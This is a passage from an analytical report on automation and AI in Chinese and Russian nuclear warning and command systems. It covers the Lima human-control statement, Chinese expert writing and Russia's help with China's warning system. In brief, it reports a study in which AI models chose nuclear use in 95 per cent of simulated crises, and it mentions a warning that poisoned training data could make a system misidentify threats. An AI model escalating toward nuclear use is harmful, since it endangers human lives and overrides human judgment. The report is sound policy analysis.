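| Subject | American text | Chinese text in English |
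|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Biden and Xi "affirmed" a need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | The leaders "stressed" the need, followed by the same words |
| Risks of AI | A need to address them and improve AI safety | No mention |
| Military AI | A need to weigh the risks and develop it "in a prudent and responsible manner" | No mention |

Only the nuclear commitment appears in both accounts. Its wording is identical, so the two sides had probably agreed on it in advance. China's account omits the sentence on military AI, but that doesn't prove Xi objected to it.

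The Chinese-language account, by Han and Yang for the state news agency Xinhua, can be read in two ways. It could mean that the leaders want to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as in the official English translation, or that they want to maintain a decision that humans control the use of those weapons. The second reading could cover more, since "use" might include sending the order and firing the missile.

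A short English report by Xinhua, *Xi, Biden affirm need to enhance international AI cooperation* (2024), added that humans should have this control "instead of AI", words that appear in neither official text's nuclear clause. The addition could limit the commitment to AI, while the official wording also seems to exclude an automatic launch system built from old-fashioned electronics. GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* also changed the meaning by reporting that humans would make any decision to "deploy" nuclear weapons. Deploying a weapon means putting it in position, which neither official text covers.

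Both official texts concern only the decision to use the weapons. They don't mention detecting a launch, assessing whether the warning is real, or planning which missiles to fire at which targets. China or the United States could use machine learning for all three and still keep the commitment, as long as a person made the final decision. Of the four levels of automation, the commitment therefore excludes only launch without a human decision.

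It may not completely exclude even that, because neither text defines "control", specifies who must have it, or provides a way to check. A leader who switched on an automatic system during a crisis could argue that a human had already made the decision.

### What Beijing has said since

China's November 2025 white paper on arms control was the first to devote a chapter to emerging fields such as outer space, cyberspace and AI (Jiang, 2026, *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*). In it, the government said that humans should "take the ultimate responsibility" for military AI and that "all relevant weapons systems" should be under human control "to prevent unauthorized actions" (Yuan, 2026, *China and AI-Military Integration*). This call for human control covers more weapons than the Lima statement. But "ultimate responsibility" is a weaker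 standard than control, because a government can take responsibility for a decision a machine made.

Chinese officials have also used "human control" in a way that allows a lot of automation. Su and Yuan (2023), in *Chinese thinking on AI integration and interaction with nuclear command and control*, quote a 2022 working paper in which China told the UN that acceptable autonomous weapons could have "a high degree of autonomy" while always remaining under human control. In a 2021 position paper, China said people should be able to suspend a weapon's operation at any time. This safeguard is useful for a drone but does little for a ballistic missile, which nobody can recall after launch.

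At the UN, China has justified its position mainly on humanitarian grounds. In an October 2025 debate on conventional weapons, its delegation called for restraint in developing AI weapons, to keep them within the laws of war and prevent indiscriminate killing and malicious use. In Geneva, Chinese diplomats have argued for setting limits early, so that countries don't develop a weapon first and try to disarm later. China also objects to "exclusive groups" and to governments that obstruct other countries' technology, which Su and Yuan take as a sign that it fears being cut off.

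None of these reasons is specific to nuclear command. The UN General Assembly resolution *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), which passed on 1 December 2025 despite American opposition, covers AI in nuclear command, control and communications generally, a much wider subject than the Lima statement's. According to the Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), great-power rivalry and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states are likely to limit what the resolution can achieve.

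China has also declined to be bound by declarations from a separate series of international meetings on responsible military AI. Yuan reports that analysts think China wants to keep as much flexibility as possible. Some Chinese experts are dissatisfied with the country's position on autonomous weapons. Su and Yuan quote one who complained of "considerable ambiguity" because China supports early regulation without making clear whether that means a ban.

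Talks with Washington resumed at the highest level in 2026. In September, Xi and President Donald Trump agreed to set up a channel on AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". After they met again in Shenzhen in November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

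This would be broader than the Lima statement, because "military decisions" could include judging a warning or choosing targets, but also weaker, because an officer who merely approves what the software recommends is "involved". Bessent's exact words, quoted in The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026), suggest that the machine makes the decision and humans take part in it, though his choice of words may mean little because he was a finance official describing the agreement from memory on television. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government had explained by late November how the understanding would work.

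### Few Chinese authors write about nuclear command

Chinese experts publish a great deal on military AI but much less on its use in nuclear command. Su and Yuan's survey for the European Leadership Network, the counterpart to Shakirov's on Russia, cites roughly 35 Chinese articles by experts and journalists, only four of which have "nuclear" in their titles. Titles are a crude measure, since other authors discuss nuclear weapons under the heading of "strategic stability". But even the passages the survey quotes from those four discuss what nuclear states in general might do with AI, and one of them follows an English-language article by the scholar James Johnson.

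The subject has since attracted more attention. Yuan's 2026 paper cites at least three Chinese pieces with "nuclear" in the title that were published between December 2024 and May 2025.

In 2020, Wu Xiaolong and two colleagues wrote that AI could compare intelligence from many sources to recognise a nuclear attack faster and more accurately, and could predict where an enemy might deploy its weapons. They also considered it technically feasible to give missile launchers more autonomy, but saw obstacles in reliability, legal and moral objections, and winning the military's trust. Their discussion of autonomy is the closest any author in the survey comes to proposing launch by machine. The article also gives a good argument against machine launch, that people are unlikely to believe an instruction from a system that can't explain its choice.

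Han Hongtao, writing in 2022, expected AI to help nuclear command survive an attack. Communication networks could repair themselves after damage, and software could protect them from hacking and jamming. Such improvements would also help a country that waits for impact before retaliating. Of all the uses in the survey, they seem the least likely to raise the risk of a mistaken launch.

Chen Xi, Ge Tengfei and Song Daoqing gave the most direct warning about false alarms, writing in 2021 that people would find it hard to intervene and stop one once AI was running the warning system. But they believed that major nuclear powers had to use AI in nuclear intelligence to gain an advantage. If other Chinese experts think the same way, awareness of the danger won't necessarily stop China from using AI this way. Su and Yuan quote a different warning, that an enemy could tamper with the data used to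 train a system so that it misidentifies what it detects.

Long Kun and Xu Nengwu were more worried about losing control of the weapons themselves. In 2022 they urged nuclear states to ban AI from nuclear command systems altogether and to keep unmanned vehicles from carrying nuclear weapons. Their proposal is much stricter than the Lima statement because a ban on AI in command systems could also rule out decision aids.

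Experts also disagree about whether AI threatens China's ability to retaliate. Zhang Dongdong argued in 2022 that machine learning could help an enemy find and destroy nuclear forces that had once been safe. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong argued in 2020 that AI would not fundamentally change how well the major powers' nuclear weapons survive an attack or get through defences. If Zhang is right, China has more reason to launch on warning. China's new silos and satellites suggest that its leaders are more worried than Jia and Wang about its ability to retaliate, but American conventional weapons and missile defences could explain that worry without AI.

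The more recent papers are cautious. Yuan finds that Chinese analysts still have relatively little trust in AI and want people to remain central. Jiang, a scholar at Fudan University, calls AI a double-edged sword that could make nuclear command faster and more resilient but could also overload leaders with information in a crisis. He cites a King's College London study in which AI models chose nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulated crises. This result is a good reason not to let such models decide whether to use nuclear weapons, but it is little evidence of how well a program would identify a missile.

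Yuan co-wrote the 2023 survey and repeats some of its conclusions almost word for word, so his agreement with it isn't independent confirmation. One of these conclusions is that Chinese experts see no clear sign that nuclear states intend to apply AI to their nuclear weapons. That view was reasonable in 2023 but is harder to defend now that the head of US Strategic Command has told Congress he wants AI in the nuclear systems architecture.

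### Intelligentised warfare

The Chinese military describes its modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation gave it modern vehicles, ships and aircraft, informatisation connects them through networks, and intelligentisation adds AI and automation. The military expects this last stage to lead to "intelligentised warfare", a phrase that appeared in China's 2019 defence white paper. It now aims to develop all three together as part of its goals for 2027.

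The main aim is to act faster than the enemy. Chinese writers borrow the American model of a cycle in which a force observes, orients itself, decides and acts. Yuan quotes a March 2026 version in which every step, including the decision, becomes "intelligent". A reader could easily take "intelligent decision-making" to mean that China plans to let machines decide on nuclear war.

But most of the examples are conventional: drones, air defence, logistics, electronic warfare and robot dogs that run on software from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In conventional fighting, commanders make many quick decisions, and a force can often survive a wrong one. A few leaders would decide on a nuclear launch, perhaps once in history, and they couldn't correct a mistake, so being slightly faster than the enemy on average is worth much less.

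The conventional projects are also short of training data. Zhao Wei and two colleagues wrote in 2022 that the military had too few examples for training AI to assess a battle and assign targets, and that many of those examples weren't labeled with the right answer. They suggested collecting more through online war games. Players could supply thousands of simulated tank battles, but nobody knows how realistic a simulated nuclear crisis would be.

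Su and Yuan also found that Chinese experts and some officers generally agree that AI at the strategic level should only assist humans, who should make the final decision. They cite only a 2019 article in the military's newspaper for this consensus, although other authors in the survey say similar things.

"Assist" can still describe a wide range of roles for AI. In 2022 Wang Yuanhang described Deep Green, an American military project whose software was meant to generate plans for a commander to choose from. The commander wouldn't need to examine each plan in detail. If China built something like this for its nuclear forces, Xi could make every decision himself and still depend on the software for his options.

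### Would the Party let a machine decide?

The best argument that China won't delegate nuclear launch to machines is that the Communist Party insists on complete control of the armed forces, a principle Mao Zedong expressed as the Party commanding the gun. Su and Yuan think this tradition could reduce some of the risks of AI. They argue that political concerns currently influence China's view of these risks more than technical ones do, and cite the removal of Rocket Force leaders as evidence.

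Jiang explicitly connects this to nuclear weapons. He wants the American and Chinese leaders to reaffirm human control so that no "other people or machines" can make unauthorised decisions, which would secure the leadership's "absolute control". The white paper's phrase about preventing "unauthorized actions" fits this idea. China's leadership has long kept most warheads away from its own missile crews, and it would probably be at least as careful with software.

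However, distrust of officers could also make automation more attractive, because machines don't join factions, take bribes or refuse orders. If Xi feared that his commanders might disobey him, he could want equipment that sent his orders straight to the missiles. Automating transmission in this way would leave the decision with Xi and increase his control. A machine that could launch without him would reduce his control. It would also depend on the engineers who built and maintained it, and Xi has been removing some of the people who worked on nuclear weapons.

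Su and colleagues raise a more serious objection, warning that AI-enabled threats could push a state towards launch on warning. In the 12-minute attack described earlier, Xi would have to delegate the launch decision in advance or accept losing the silos. The Party's insistence on central control makes him more likely to accept the loss.

Jiang reports that some Chinese experts consider no first use a solution to the problem because it simplifies nuclear command and relieves time pressure. This works only if China waits for the first explosions before retaliating. If China treats an enemy launch as the start of the attack, as the 2013 *Science of Military Strategy* does, it can keep its pledge and still lose most of that benefit.

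The political argument is much weaker when it comes to warning and assessment. Xi could keep sole authority to launch while software determined almost everything he knew about the attack. Suppose, for illustration, that the software wrongly reports a serious attack once in ten years. With ten minutes to check, officers catch 99 per cent of these errors, and with one minute they catch half. The chance that a false report reaches Xi as a confirmed attack is then

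0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or once in 1,000 years, with ten minutes

0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 a year, or once in 20 years, with one minute.

Xi has the same authority in both cases, and both would satisfy the Lima statement. China is therefore unlikely to let a machine make the launch decision, but its leaders' desire for control gives them little reason to keep AI out of the earlier steps, and pressure to launch quickly is a reason to use it there.

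### AI in China's own nuclear command

No public source confirms that China uses AI in its nuclear command system. Yuan writes that information about how far China has integrated AI into its nuclear forces is "hard to come by". The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026) says that AI enhances China's command, communications, intelligence and surveillance functions. Conventional forces also use these functions, so this doesn't show that AI is involved in nuclear launch orders. SIPRI relied partly on technical, media and industry reports because governments haven't made their policies clear.

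Yuan's statement that nuclear command systems increasingly rely on expert systems and deep learning is poor evidence of what China has installed. It could be read as describing China because it comes shortly after his discussion of the country's nuclear modernisation. But almost the same sentence appears in the 2023 survey as a quotation from a Chinese article about "nuclear powers" in general, so it is a Chinese author's general claim about several countries.

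Su and Yuan found that Chinese discussions of AI in nuclear command focus on China's competitors, especially the United States. Chinese writers may be studying foreign systems to learn what to copy, and officers may find it safer to publish on American nuclear command than on their own. The articles show what interests Chinese experts but not which ideas the military has adopted. In *Emerging Technologies, Emerging Challenges*, Kania (2019) described her study of the technologies China might use in nuclear command as an initial assessment. Seven years later, outsiders can describe the possible uses in more detail but still can't identify one that is in service.

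Jiang recommends that China and the United States promise not to attack each other's AI systems within nuclear command, including by corrupting their data. The promise would be useful only if both countries had such systems or planned to build them, so the proposal is a small hint that Chinese experts expect AI in both countries' nuclear command. But Jiang is a university scholar, and he writes that academics have a limited understanding of how far militaries have applied AI.

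AI could also enter nuclear command without anyone specifically deciding to put it there. Yuan warns that nuclear and conventional forces may share command equipment, so AI introduced for conventional operations could affect nuclear ones. For example, if the Rocket Force gave its conventional brigades a program that sorted reports and recommended targets, and a nuclear brigade used the same network, the program could influence what nuclear commanders knew.

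## Russia's help with China's warning system

On 3 October 2019 Vladimir Putin told the Valdai Discussion Club that Russia was helping China create a missile attack warning system, as TASS reported in *Russia helping China to create early missile warning system, says Putin*. He said the system would drastically improve China's defences, since only Russia and the United States had such systems. The next day his spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, declined to say when it would become operational, according to RFE/RL's *Putin*.

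Specialists had heard of the idea before. According to Stefanovich, who commented on the announcement in 2019, the Russian general Evgeny Buzhinsky had mentioned it at a Moscow think tank's conference that May, and China had reportedly asked more than once to study Russia's experience.

### What else came out

Sergei Boyev, who ran the Russian company Vympel and was chief designer of Russia's own warning system, gave the most useful details. On 4 October 2019 he said his specialists were modelling China's future national system, but he refused to elaborate.

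The Russian business newspaper Vedomosti then reported a contract worth about $60 million to develop software for the system. *Russia Exports Its Missile Early-Warning Knowhow to China* (Felgenhauer, Jamestown Foundation, 2019) and *Russia-China Strategic Alliance Gets a New Boost with Missile Early Warning System* (The Diplomat, 2019) repeat the figure in English, but both rely on Vedomosti, so neither confirms it independently. According to The Diplomat, Vympel would do much of the work together with the Comet research institute, which designs Russia's warning satellites. Neither article gives a deadline, names the Chinese customer or describes what the software was supposed to do.

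If an engineer cost $50,000 a year, the $60 million would pay for 240 engineers for five years. That is enough for a detailed simulation and a good deal of working software, but not for a network of radars and satellites. Felgenhauer mentions that Russia's defence ministry was then suing a single space company for $78 million for failing to meet obligations that included producing Tundra satellites.

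China's ambassador in Moscow, Zhang Hanhui, confirmed the project on 18 October. He said that China hoped for good results, that the system would be defensive and that the work was in its initial phase, according to TASS's *China hopes for success of work with Russia to create warning system* (2019).

In August 2020, Boyev said work had started on some elements under signed contracts, "in particular, in the area of space control", which means tracking objects in orbit (TASS, *Russia achieves certain success in helping China*, 2020). He said it was too early to talk about a full system because the preliminary studies weren't finished, and that the pandemic made it hard to give a date. The two countries were apparently still working out what to build almost a year after Putin's announcement.

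Space control is a sensible place to start, because it is less secret than missile warning and helps to reduce false alarms.

### Forms the help could take

Analysts have suggested several forms of Russian help, ranging from advice to a shared network. Each would give China something different, and outsiders would notice some much more easily than others.

| Form of help | What China would gain | What trace it would leave |
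|---|---|---|
| Modelling and system design | A tested plan for placing sensors and combining their data | Contracts and engineers' travel, but nothing on satellite pictures |
| Radar designs or parts | Faster construction or better performance | Customs records, and perhaps buildings that resemble Russian radars |
| Satellite technology | Better sensors, or better software for rejecting false alarms | Very little, since nobody outside can inspect the sensor |
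| Training | Officers with practice in telling real launches from false ones | Travel records at most |
| Shared warning data | Earlier warning, or a second opinion on an alert | A public agreement, or a data link that only intelligence agencies would detect |

Stefanovich thought in 2019 that the help was probably limited to consultancy. If Russia delivered equipment, he expected it to be radar parts, because Russia had largely finished its new radar network but not its satellites. Boyev's remarks about modelling fit this view.

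The value of Russian training to China may be underrated. By 2019 Russia had almost 50 years of experience with missile warning, including the false alarms of 1978 and 1983. Sensor recordings from such false alarms would be valuable for testing Chinese software, and China couldn't quickly produce its own. It is not known whether Russia offered any.

Both countries had reasons to limit their cooperation. China-US Focus' *China Russia and Missile Diplomacy* points out that a state is more exposed to attack if another state can deceive its warning technology, and that China has copied Russian weapons before. CEPA, an American think tank, traces recent Chinese advances in radar partly to Russian designs. China's risk was that anyone who models a warning system learns where its gaps are. Beijing could have limited this risk by taking Russian advice on general design and choosing the final sites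 and settings itself.

### What shared data would be worth

Song Zhongping, a military analyst in Hong Kong, expected the project to lead to a joint warning system. In remarks quoted by The Diplomat, he said American missiles aimed at China would probably come over the Arctic, so Russia's system would detect them and Moscow could alert Beijing.

Russia's radars would give China little or no extra warning time in that case. A missile flying from North Dakota to Beijing would peak at a height of about 1,200 km near Wrangel Island, off Russia's north-eastern coast. By the horizon formula used earlier, a radar could detect it there from up to 3,600 km away. The Voronezh radar at Yeniseysk, in Siberia, is about 3,800 km from that point. Even if that radar faced the right way, it would detect the warhead about a minute after the peak, 16 minutes into the flight. China's own radar in Heilongjiang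 would detect it at about minute 15.

Russian satellite data would have been much more useful in 2019. China's one suspected warning satellite in geosynchronous orbit, TJS-2, was over the Indian Ocean and couldn't view the American silos. Russia had launched three Tundra satellites, which could view them for part of each orbit. If Moscow had passed on an alert within five minutes of launch, Beijing would have had ten more minutes than with radar alone.

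That advantage has shrunk since China moved its TJS-7 satellite to the longitude of the American silos in November 2022. Russia may have as few as one working Tundra satellite. If the two countries exchanged data today, Russia might well gain more than China.

There is no public evidence that the Russian and Chinese warning systems are linked. Asia Times noted in 2019 that nobody had disclosed whether they would be, and nobody has since. The Diplomat doubted that they would be, because warning systems are among a state's most closely guarded assets and the two countries have fought each other in the past. Russia's radar at Orsk still covers western China.

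A more modest arrangement would use foreign data only to check an alert. If China's satellites reported an attack and well-placed Russian ones detected nothing, Chinese officers would have good reason to doubt the report. They would also have to trust that Russia was telling the truth, which is easier when a mistake could lead to nuclear war near Russia's border. Stefanovich points out that Russia and China already notify each other of certain missile launches under a 2010 agreement, and he thinks they might develop common protocols for exchanging warning data.

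### A transfer, a sale or a signal

Dmitri Trenin, then director of the Carnegie Moscow Center, concluded in *How Cozy Is Russia and China's Military Relationship?* (2019) that Russia would help China build and upgrade radars, satellites and data centres rather than sell it a complete system. He thought this help could allow China to adopt launch on warning. He saw little danger for Russia, because better warning would give China only a small advantage if relations worsened.

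Felgenhauer paid more attention to the money, describing hopes in Moscow that the software contract would lead to larger ones. If China also bought the S-500, Russia's newest air and missile defence system, Russia could earn billions and influence how China's warning and missile defence networks fitted together.

The Diplomat treated the announcement mainly as a sign of political alignment, driven by both countries' conflicts with the United States. Putin had begun calling the relationship an alliance a month earlier. Peskov's response supports this reading, since he gave no technical details but said the project showed how close the two countries were, even in the most sensitive areas.

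In *Tacit Alliance*, Kashin (2019) argued that military cooperation with China did almost no harm to Russia's security while creating difficulties for the United States, strengthening a key partnership and bringing in money. Duchâtel, in *How China is relying on Russia to achieve ‘strategic stability’*, was less sure that the harm was so small, and asked whether Russia would weaken its own nuclear superiority over China to strengthen China against Washington.

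The political reading best explains the timing, because Putin announced the project before the preliminary studies were complete. The commercial hopes have largely not been met. No sale of the S-500 to China has become public, and Russia's share of China's arms imports fell from around 70 per cent in 2020 to roughly 40 per cent in 2024, according to The Diplomat's *Partners in Deterrence* (2025). Trenin's reading is the hardest to test, because much of the help he expected would be invisible to outsiders, but nothing published since 2019 shows that Russia supplied a radar or a satellite.

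Putin said only that Russia was helping China with a Chinese system, and Felgenhauer reported no immediate plans for a joint one. Later descriptions have made the project sound larger than it was. CSIS's *The Changing Nature and Implications of Russian Military Transfers to China* calls it a "joint early warning system project" and the two countries' first joint strategic weapons project since the early Cold War.

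Russian experts quoted in TASS's *China’s new missile warning system to reduce probability of big war* said Russia's help would make conflict between nuclear powers less likely. Trenin agreed that a reliable Chinese system should make all sides more confident. Felgenhauer argued that without such systems, Russia and the United States would be "blind" and often tempted to launch by mistake.

China's history is a counterexample to that last argument. China managed for more than 50 years without a full warning system because it planned to wait for an attack before retaliating. A country with no warning sensors also can't receive a false alarm from them. Better warning reduces the danger if a government already intends to launch early, but it can increase the danger if a government that had planned to wait adopts early launch because of it. Stefanovich similarly thought that a system that only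 informed China's leaders would be beneficial, but that one tied to preventive strikes or missile defence could lead to a larger arms race.

### The trail from 2020 to 2026

Neither government seems to have announced that the work was finished or cancelled. In May 2025 Putin and Xi Jinping promised to deepen "practical cooperation" on strategic stability without saying what that meant. The two countries held talks on missile defence in 2023 and 2024, but The Diplomat found no evidence of whether they discussed the warning system.

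Russia and China have also held joint missile-defence exercises. The first two, in 2016 and 2017, were computer simulations, and in October 2019 Stefanovich expected a third soon. Business Recorder's *China and Russia hold third joint anti-missile drills on Russian territory* (2025) reports that China's defence ministry announced a third only in December 2025, a month after another round of talks. If both were counting the same series, the exercise took place about six years later than Stefanovich expected. That delay doesn't suggest that the two militaries were connecting their warning networks. Even a successful exercise wouldn't prove that they had connected them, because officers can practise on simulated data without linking real sensors.

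The best evidence of closer cooperation concerns interceptors. *Shooting Starlink*, a joint investigation by The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde published in July 2026, describes leaked documents from secret Russian-Chinese meetings. One is a June 2023 protocol for jointly developing a system to shoot down ballistic and hypersonic missiles in the last part of their flight. The Russian side included Almaz-Antey, the group that includes the Comet institute. Flight records match the names and dates given for the Chinese delegation, and senior participants were still travelling between the two countries in 2025.

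The protocol covers "automated control" of defensive missiles and has no connection to nuclear launch orders. Interceptors work much better when their radars are told where to look, so a joint defence system would give the two countries a new reason to share warning data. The protocol also makes it less likely that secrecy alone would have stopped Russia from helping with the warning system. China had already bought Russia's S-400, so Pavel Luzin, an analyst quoted by The Insider, overstated the change for air defence when he called this class of technology "the holy of holies", something Russia had never wanted to share.

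Another leak, of documents from companies owned by the Russian state conglomerate Rostec, shows that a software project can run for years without public notice. In 2019, the year of Putin's announcement, China signed a contract worth about $36 million for Russian software and hardware to automate the command of its airborne troops. Russia was supposed to finish the project, called "Sword", by the end of 2022. The Kyiv Independent's *Secret visits to Moscow by China’s military expose deep defense cooperation* reports that work was still going on in the first half of 2025 and attributes the delay to the pandemic, bureaucracy and a subcontractor's money problems.

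The same could have happened to the warning contract. It was larger and more sensitive, the pandemic delayed it too, and it might still be unfinished. The Rostec documents don't mention the contract, but that means little because Comet belongs to a different group.

American sources have added almost nothing. The day after Putin spoke, Dahlgren (2019) wrote in *Russia Aiding China On Missile Early Warning System* that details of the arrangement were unknown. The Pentagon's December 2025 findings give detection and alert times for China's system but attribute none of it to Russia. The Pentagon may have seen no sign of Russian work, or may have left it out to protect its sources. It was also describing what China can do rather than where the technology came from.

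*A Marriage of Convenience?* (Maggard 2026), a report for the American research organisation C4ADS, surveys Russian-Chinese cooperation on advanced weapons. None of its case studies is about missile warning, but the survey covers conventional weapons, so this is weak evidence about Russian help in that area. More usefully, it finds that Beijing appears to have limited cooperation that didn't serve China's own technological ambitions. If so, China would be more likely to buy Russian knowledge than Russian radars.

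### How much of China's system could be Russian?

The dates suggest that Russia contributed little to the hardware. Photographs of the large radar in Heilongjiang appeared in 2015, and Dahlgren counted several long-range radars in China by 2019. China launched TJS-2 in January 2017. It launched TJS-5 three months after Putin's announcement, so the satellite's design must have been finished long before the announcement. Russia may have helped earlier without announcing it, but the project Putin described can't explain equipment that already existed.

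Russia's influence on later equipment is harder to judge. China built the new array at Yiyuan between November 2019 and February 2022, so Russian advice could have reached its designers. But China had already built similar radars without help from the 2019 project.

TJS-13, launched in December 2024, looks at first like better evidence, because its elongated orbit is tilted 63 degrees, like those of the Tundras. The explanation is physics. The Earth's bulge at the equator slowly turns most elongated orbits, which moves their highest point away from where the operators want it. The rate is proportional to

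5cos²i − 1,

where i is the tilt. It is zero when cos²i = 1/5, or i ≈ 63.4 degrees. Any country that wants a satellite to stay high above the far north for much of the day will choose about this tilt, with or without Russian help.

After 2014, Russia also had little to teach China about operating warning satellites in geosynchronous orbit. It lost its last one that year and has launched none since.

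Russian influence is most plausible in the software, the catalogue of orbiting objects and the overall plan, which are the areas Boyev and Vedomosti mentioned. Outsiders can't see these parts. They could matter more than one would expect from the $60 million, because software that combines the sensors' data helps determine what China's leaders are told about an attack.

### Assumptions inside the software

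No public account of the project mentions machine learning. Modelling a warning system and writing its software are ordinary automation, of the kind the Soviet Union was already doing in the 1970s. But fixed-rule software also relies on its designers' judgments about what an attack looks like, so a program designed for Russia might not suit China.

Take Petrov's reasoning that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles. The earlier example assumed that only one real attack in 100 would begin that way, while half of all false alarms would look that small. This makes sense for a country with thousands of warheads. China's arsenal in 2019 was so much smaller that a small first strike on it was less absurd. Suppose that one real attack on China in five would start with five missiles. In a crisis, with a one in 1,000 chance of attack before the alarm, the odds that the alarm was real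 would be

9.9 × (0.2 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 4 to 1,

or about 80 per cent. With the assumption made for the Soviet Union, the same alarm had about a one in six chance of being real. An officer who saw only the result would have no way of knowing that it depended on a guess about the enemy's plans.

Russian practice could also affect whether an officer must approve a warning before China's system releases it. According to Ryabikhin, Russia's software releases warnings without anyone's approval. If Vympel's engineers modelled China's system on Russia's, they might have left out an officer's approval because it adds delay. Leaving it out would suit a country that plans to launch on warning, a practice that China's chief arms control diplomat still rejected in 2019.

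There is no evidence that China adopted any of these assumptions, and its engineers have published extensively on false alarms. They could easily change a threshold if Russia supplied the source code and explained how its designers had chosen the numbers. If Russia delivered only a compiled program, they would have to discover its assumptions by testing it, and they might miss one that mattered only in an unusual attack.

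## What the cases share, where they differ and how far the evidence can be trusted

Good public evidence shows that machines process warning signals in both Russia and China, and that they transmit launch orders in Russia. None of the cases shows machine learning in use in a nuclear warning or command system. The only serious claim that a machine could fire missiles without a final human decision concerns how Russia transmits launch orders.

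| Case | Automation the evidence supports | Best source | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia's warning system | Fixed-rule processing, with warnings that probably go out without an officer's approval | Ryabikhin on the software, independent trackers on the satellites | Whether the satellites' sensors work |
| Russia's launch orders | Automated transmission | Karakayev's statements and Ryabikhin's account | What missile crews must do, and how Perimeter works now |
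| Russian doctrine | None, since the policy leaves the decision to the president | The Basic Principles | What counts as "reliable" information |
| Russian research | Proposals for decision aids, and one test on air conditioners | Shakirov's survey | Which proposals reached the missile forces |
| China's warning system | Fixed-rule processing, inferred from the speed of alerts | The Pentagon's 2025 report and satellite orbits | Whether an officer approves an alert |
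| China's launch posture | Nothing specific, though fast launches would need automated transmission | Satellite images of the silos | How many missiles carry warheads |
| Chinese statements | A human decision to launch, with AI allowed in earlier steps | The two Lima texts | What "control" means |
| Russian-Chinese project | Ordinary modelling and software | Boyev's remarks | What Russia delivered |

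Russia keeps a large force ready and has an automated network for launching it, but as few as one of its new warning satellites may work. China has newer satellites but probably only a few dozen warheads on launchers. A false alarm would be more dangerous in Russia today because it has far more missiles ready to launch.

The two governments' public statements also mislead, and anyone relying on them will probably overestimate what Russia has in service and underestimate what China has. Russian officials tend to announce equipment early, as they did with the fifth-generation combat control system promised for 2016, while Chinese officials tend to say nothing or use another name, as with the warning satellites that China calls communication tests.

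The eight rows rest on fewer independent sources than they seem to. Shakirov's survey is the source for Suchkov's account of the warning officers, Karakayev's statement about launch orders and many of the research proposals, so a mistake in it could affect three rows. Saltini found that all five of the nuclear states she studied want people to oversee nuclear decisions, but her project commissioned Shakirov's survey and its Chinese counterpart, so her finding isn't independent confirmation. For China, the alert times, the loaded silos and the interpretation of the December 2024 launches all come from the Pentagon.

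### What a promise of human control is worth

Official statements, such as Karakayev's assurance about launch orders and the Lima statement, are often true but narrower than they sound. As Saltini notes, it is unclear how far the nuclear states mean the same thing by keeping a human in the loop.

A promise of human control is weak evidence even if its wording is clear, because a state without such control has good reason to make the same promise. Suppose an analyst is 70 per cent confident that a state keeps full human control over nuclear launch. Suppose also that a state with such control would claim it 95 per cent of the time, and a state without it 80 per cent of the time. After hearing the claim, the analyst should be

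(0.70 × 0.95) ÷ (0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 0.735

or about 73.5 per cent confident. The promise has added only three and a half points.

A refusal to make the promise would be much more informative. With the same figures, the analyst's confidence would fall to

(0.70 × 0.05) ÷ (0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.20) ≈ 0.37.

In May 2024 a US State Department official, Paul Dean, said the United States would never leave a decision to use nuclear weapons to AI, and urged Russia and China to say the same, according to *Waltzing into uncertainty* (Zatsepina, 2026). China did so that November. Russia doesn't appear to have made a comparable formal pledge. On the figures above, Russia's silence would be stronger evidence than China's agreement, but those figures are based on the assumption that a state with nothing to hide would almost always make the pledge. Russia had other reasons to refuse an American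 request, because it was fighting an army that the United States was helping to arm.

Ten officials' statements add little to one, because officials of one government usually repeat one policy. The correct figure therefore stays close to 73.5 per cent. If the analyst treated the ten statements as independent evidence, the same arithmetic would raise the 70 per cent to about 93 per cent. Even a true promise does not show how well the person in control would judge a warning, a weakness that *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* illustrates.

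### American forecasts of China's arsenal

US intelligence summaries are hard to check because the agencies rarely publish the evidence behind them. The agencies' predictions are the weakest part of their record on China.

Kristensen's *No, China Does Not Have 3,000 Nuclear Weapons* reports that in 1984 the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that China had 360 warheads, and projected 592 by 1989 and 818 by 1994. Declassified American estimates from the mid-1990s put the arsenal at 200 to 300 warheads, so the 1994 projection was roughly three to four times too high. The 1984 estimate was probably too high as well, since there is no sign that China cut its arsenal in between.

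Forecasts can also be too low. In 2009, an American assessment judged that China probably had enough nuclear material for its immediate needs. Kristensen inferred from this in 2011 that no vast expansion was in sight. His forecast held for about eight years, but China's arsenal has now grown from the 240 warheads he counted in 2011 to an estimated 620.

The Pentagon's claims about China's present equipment deserve more trust than its forecast of more than 1,000 warheads by 2030, because outsiders can check some of the claims against satellite orbits and pictures of silos. They can't yet check the forecast, and the assumptions behind it aren't public.

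### The tunnels and the 3,000 warheads

The best-known mistake in this field is a 2011 estimate of China's nuclear arsenal, which started from the correct observation that China had underground missile facilities. Phillip Karber, a former US Defense Department strategist, presented the estimate in a study of those facilities. According to Georgetown University's *GU Students Help Discover China’s Hidden Nuclear Tunnels*, about 20 of his students there spent three years collecting material from military journals, blogs, news clips, online videos and television docudramas. They concluded that China had about 3,000 miles (4,800 km) of tunnels. The study suggested that these might hide as many as 3,000 nuclear warheads, though VOA gave the range as 2,000 to 4,000.

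The tunnels did exist, and a Pentagon report that year had mentioned possibly 5,000 km of them, according to SpaceWar's *US experts skeptical over report on China nuclear force*. But it was a mistake to treat their length as evidence of the number of warheads.

Warheads need plutonium, and China had too little. Kristensen calculated that 3,000 thermonuclear warheads would take 9 to 12 tonnes, or 3 to 4 kg each. China had about 1.8 tonnes left after its nuclear tests, enough for

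1,800 ÷ 4 = 450 warheads

1,800 ÷ 3 = 600 warheads.

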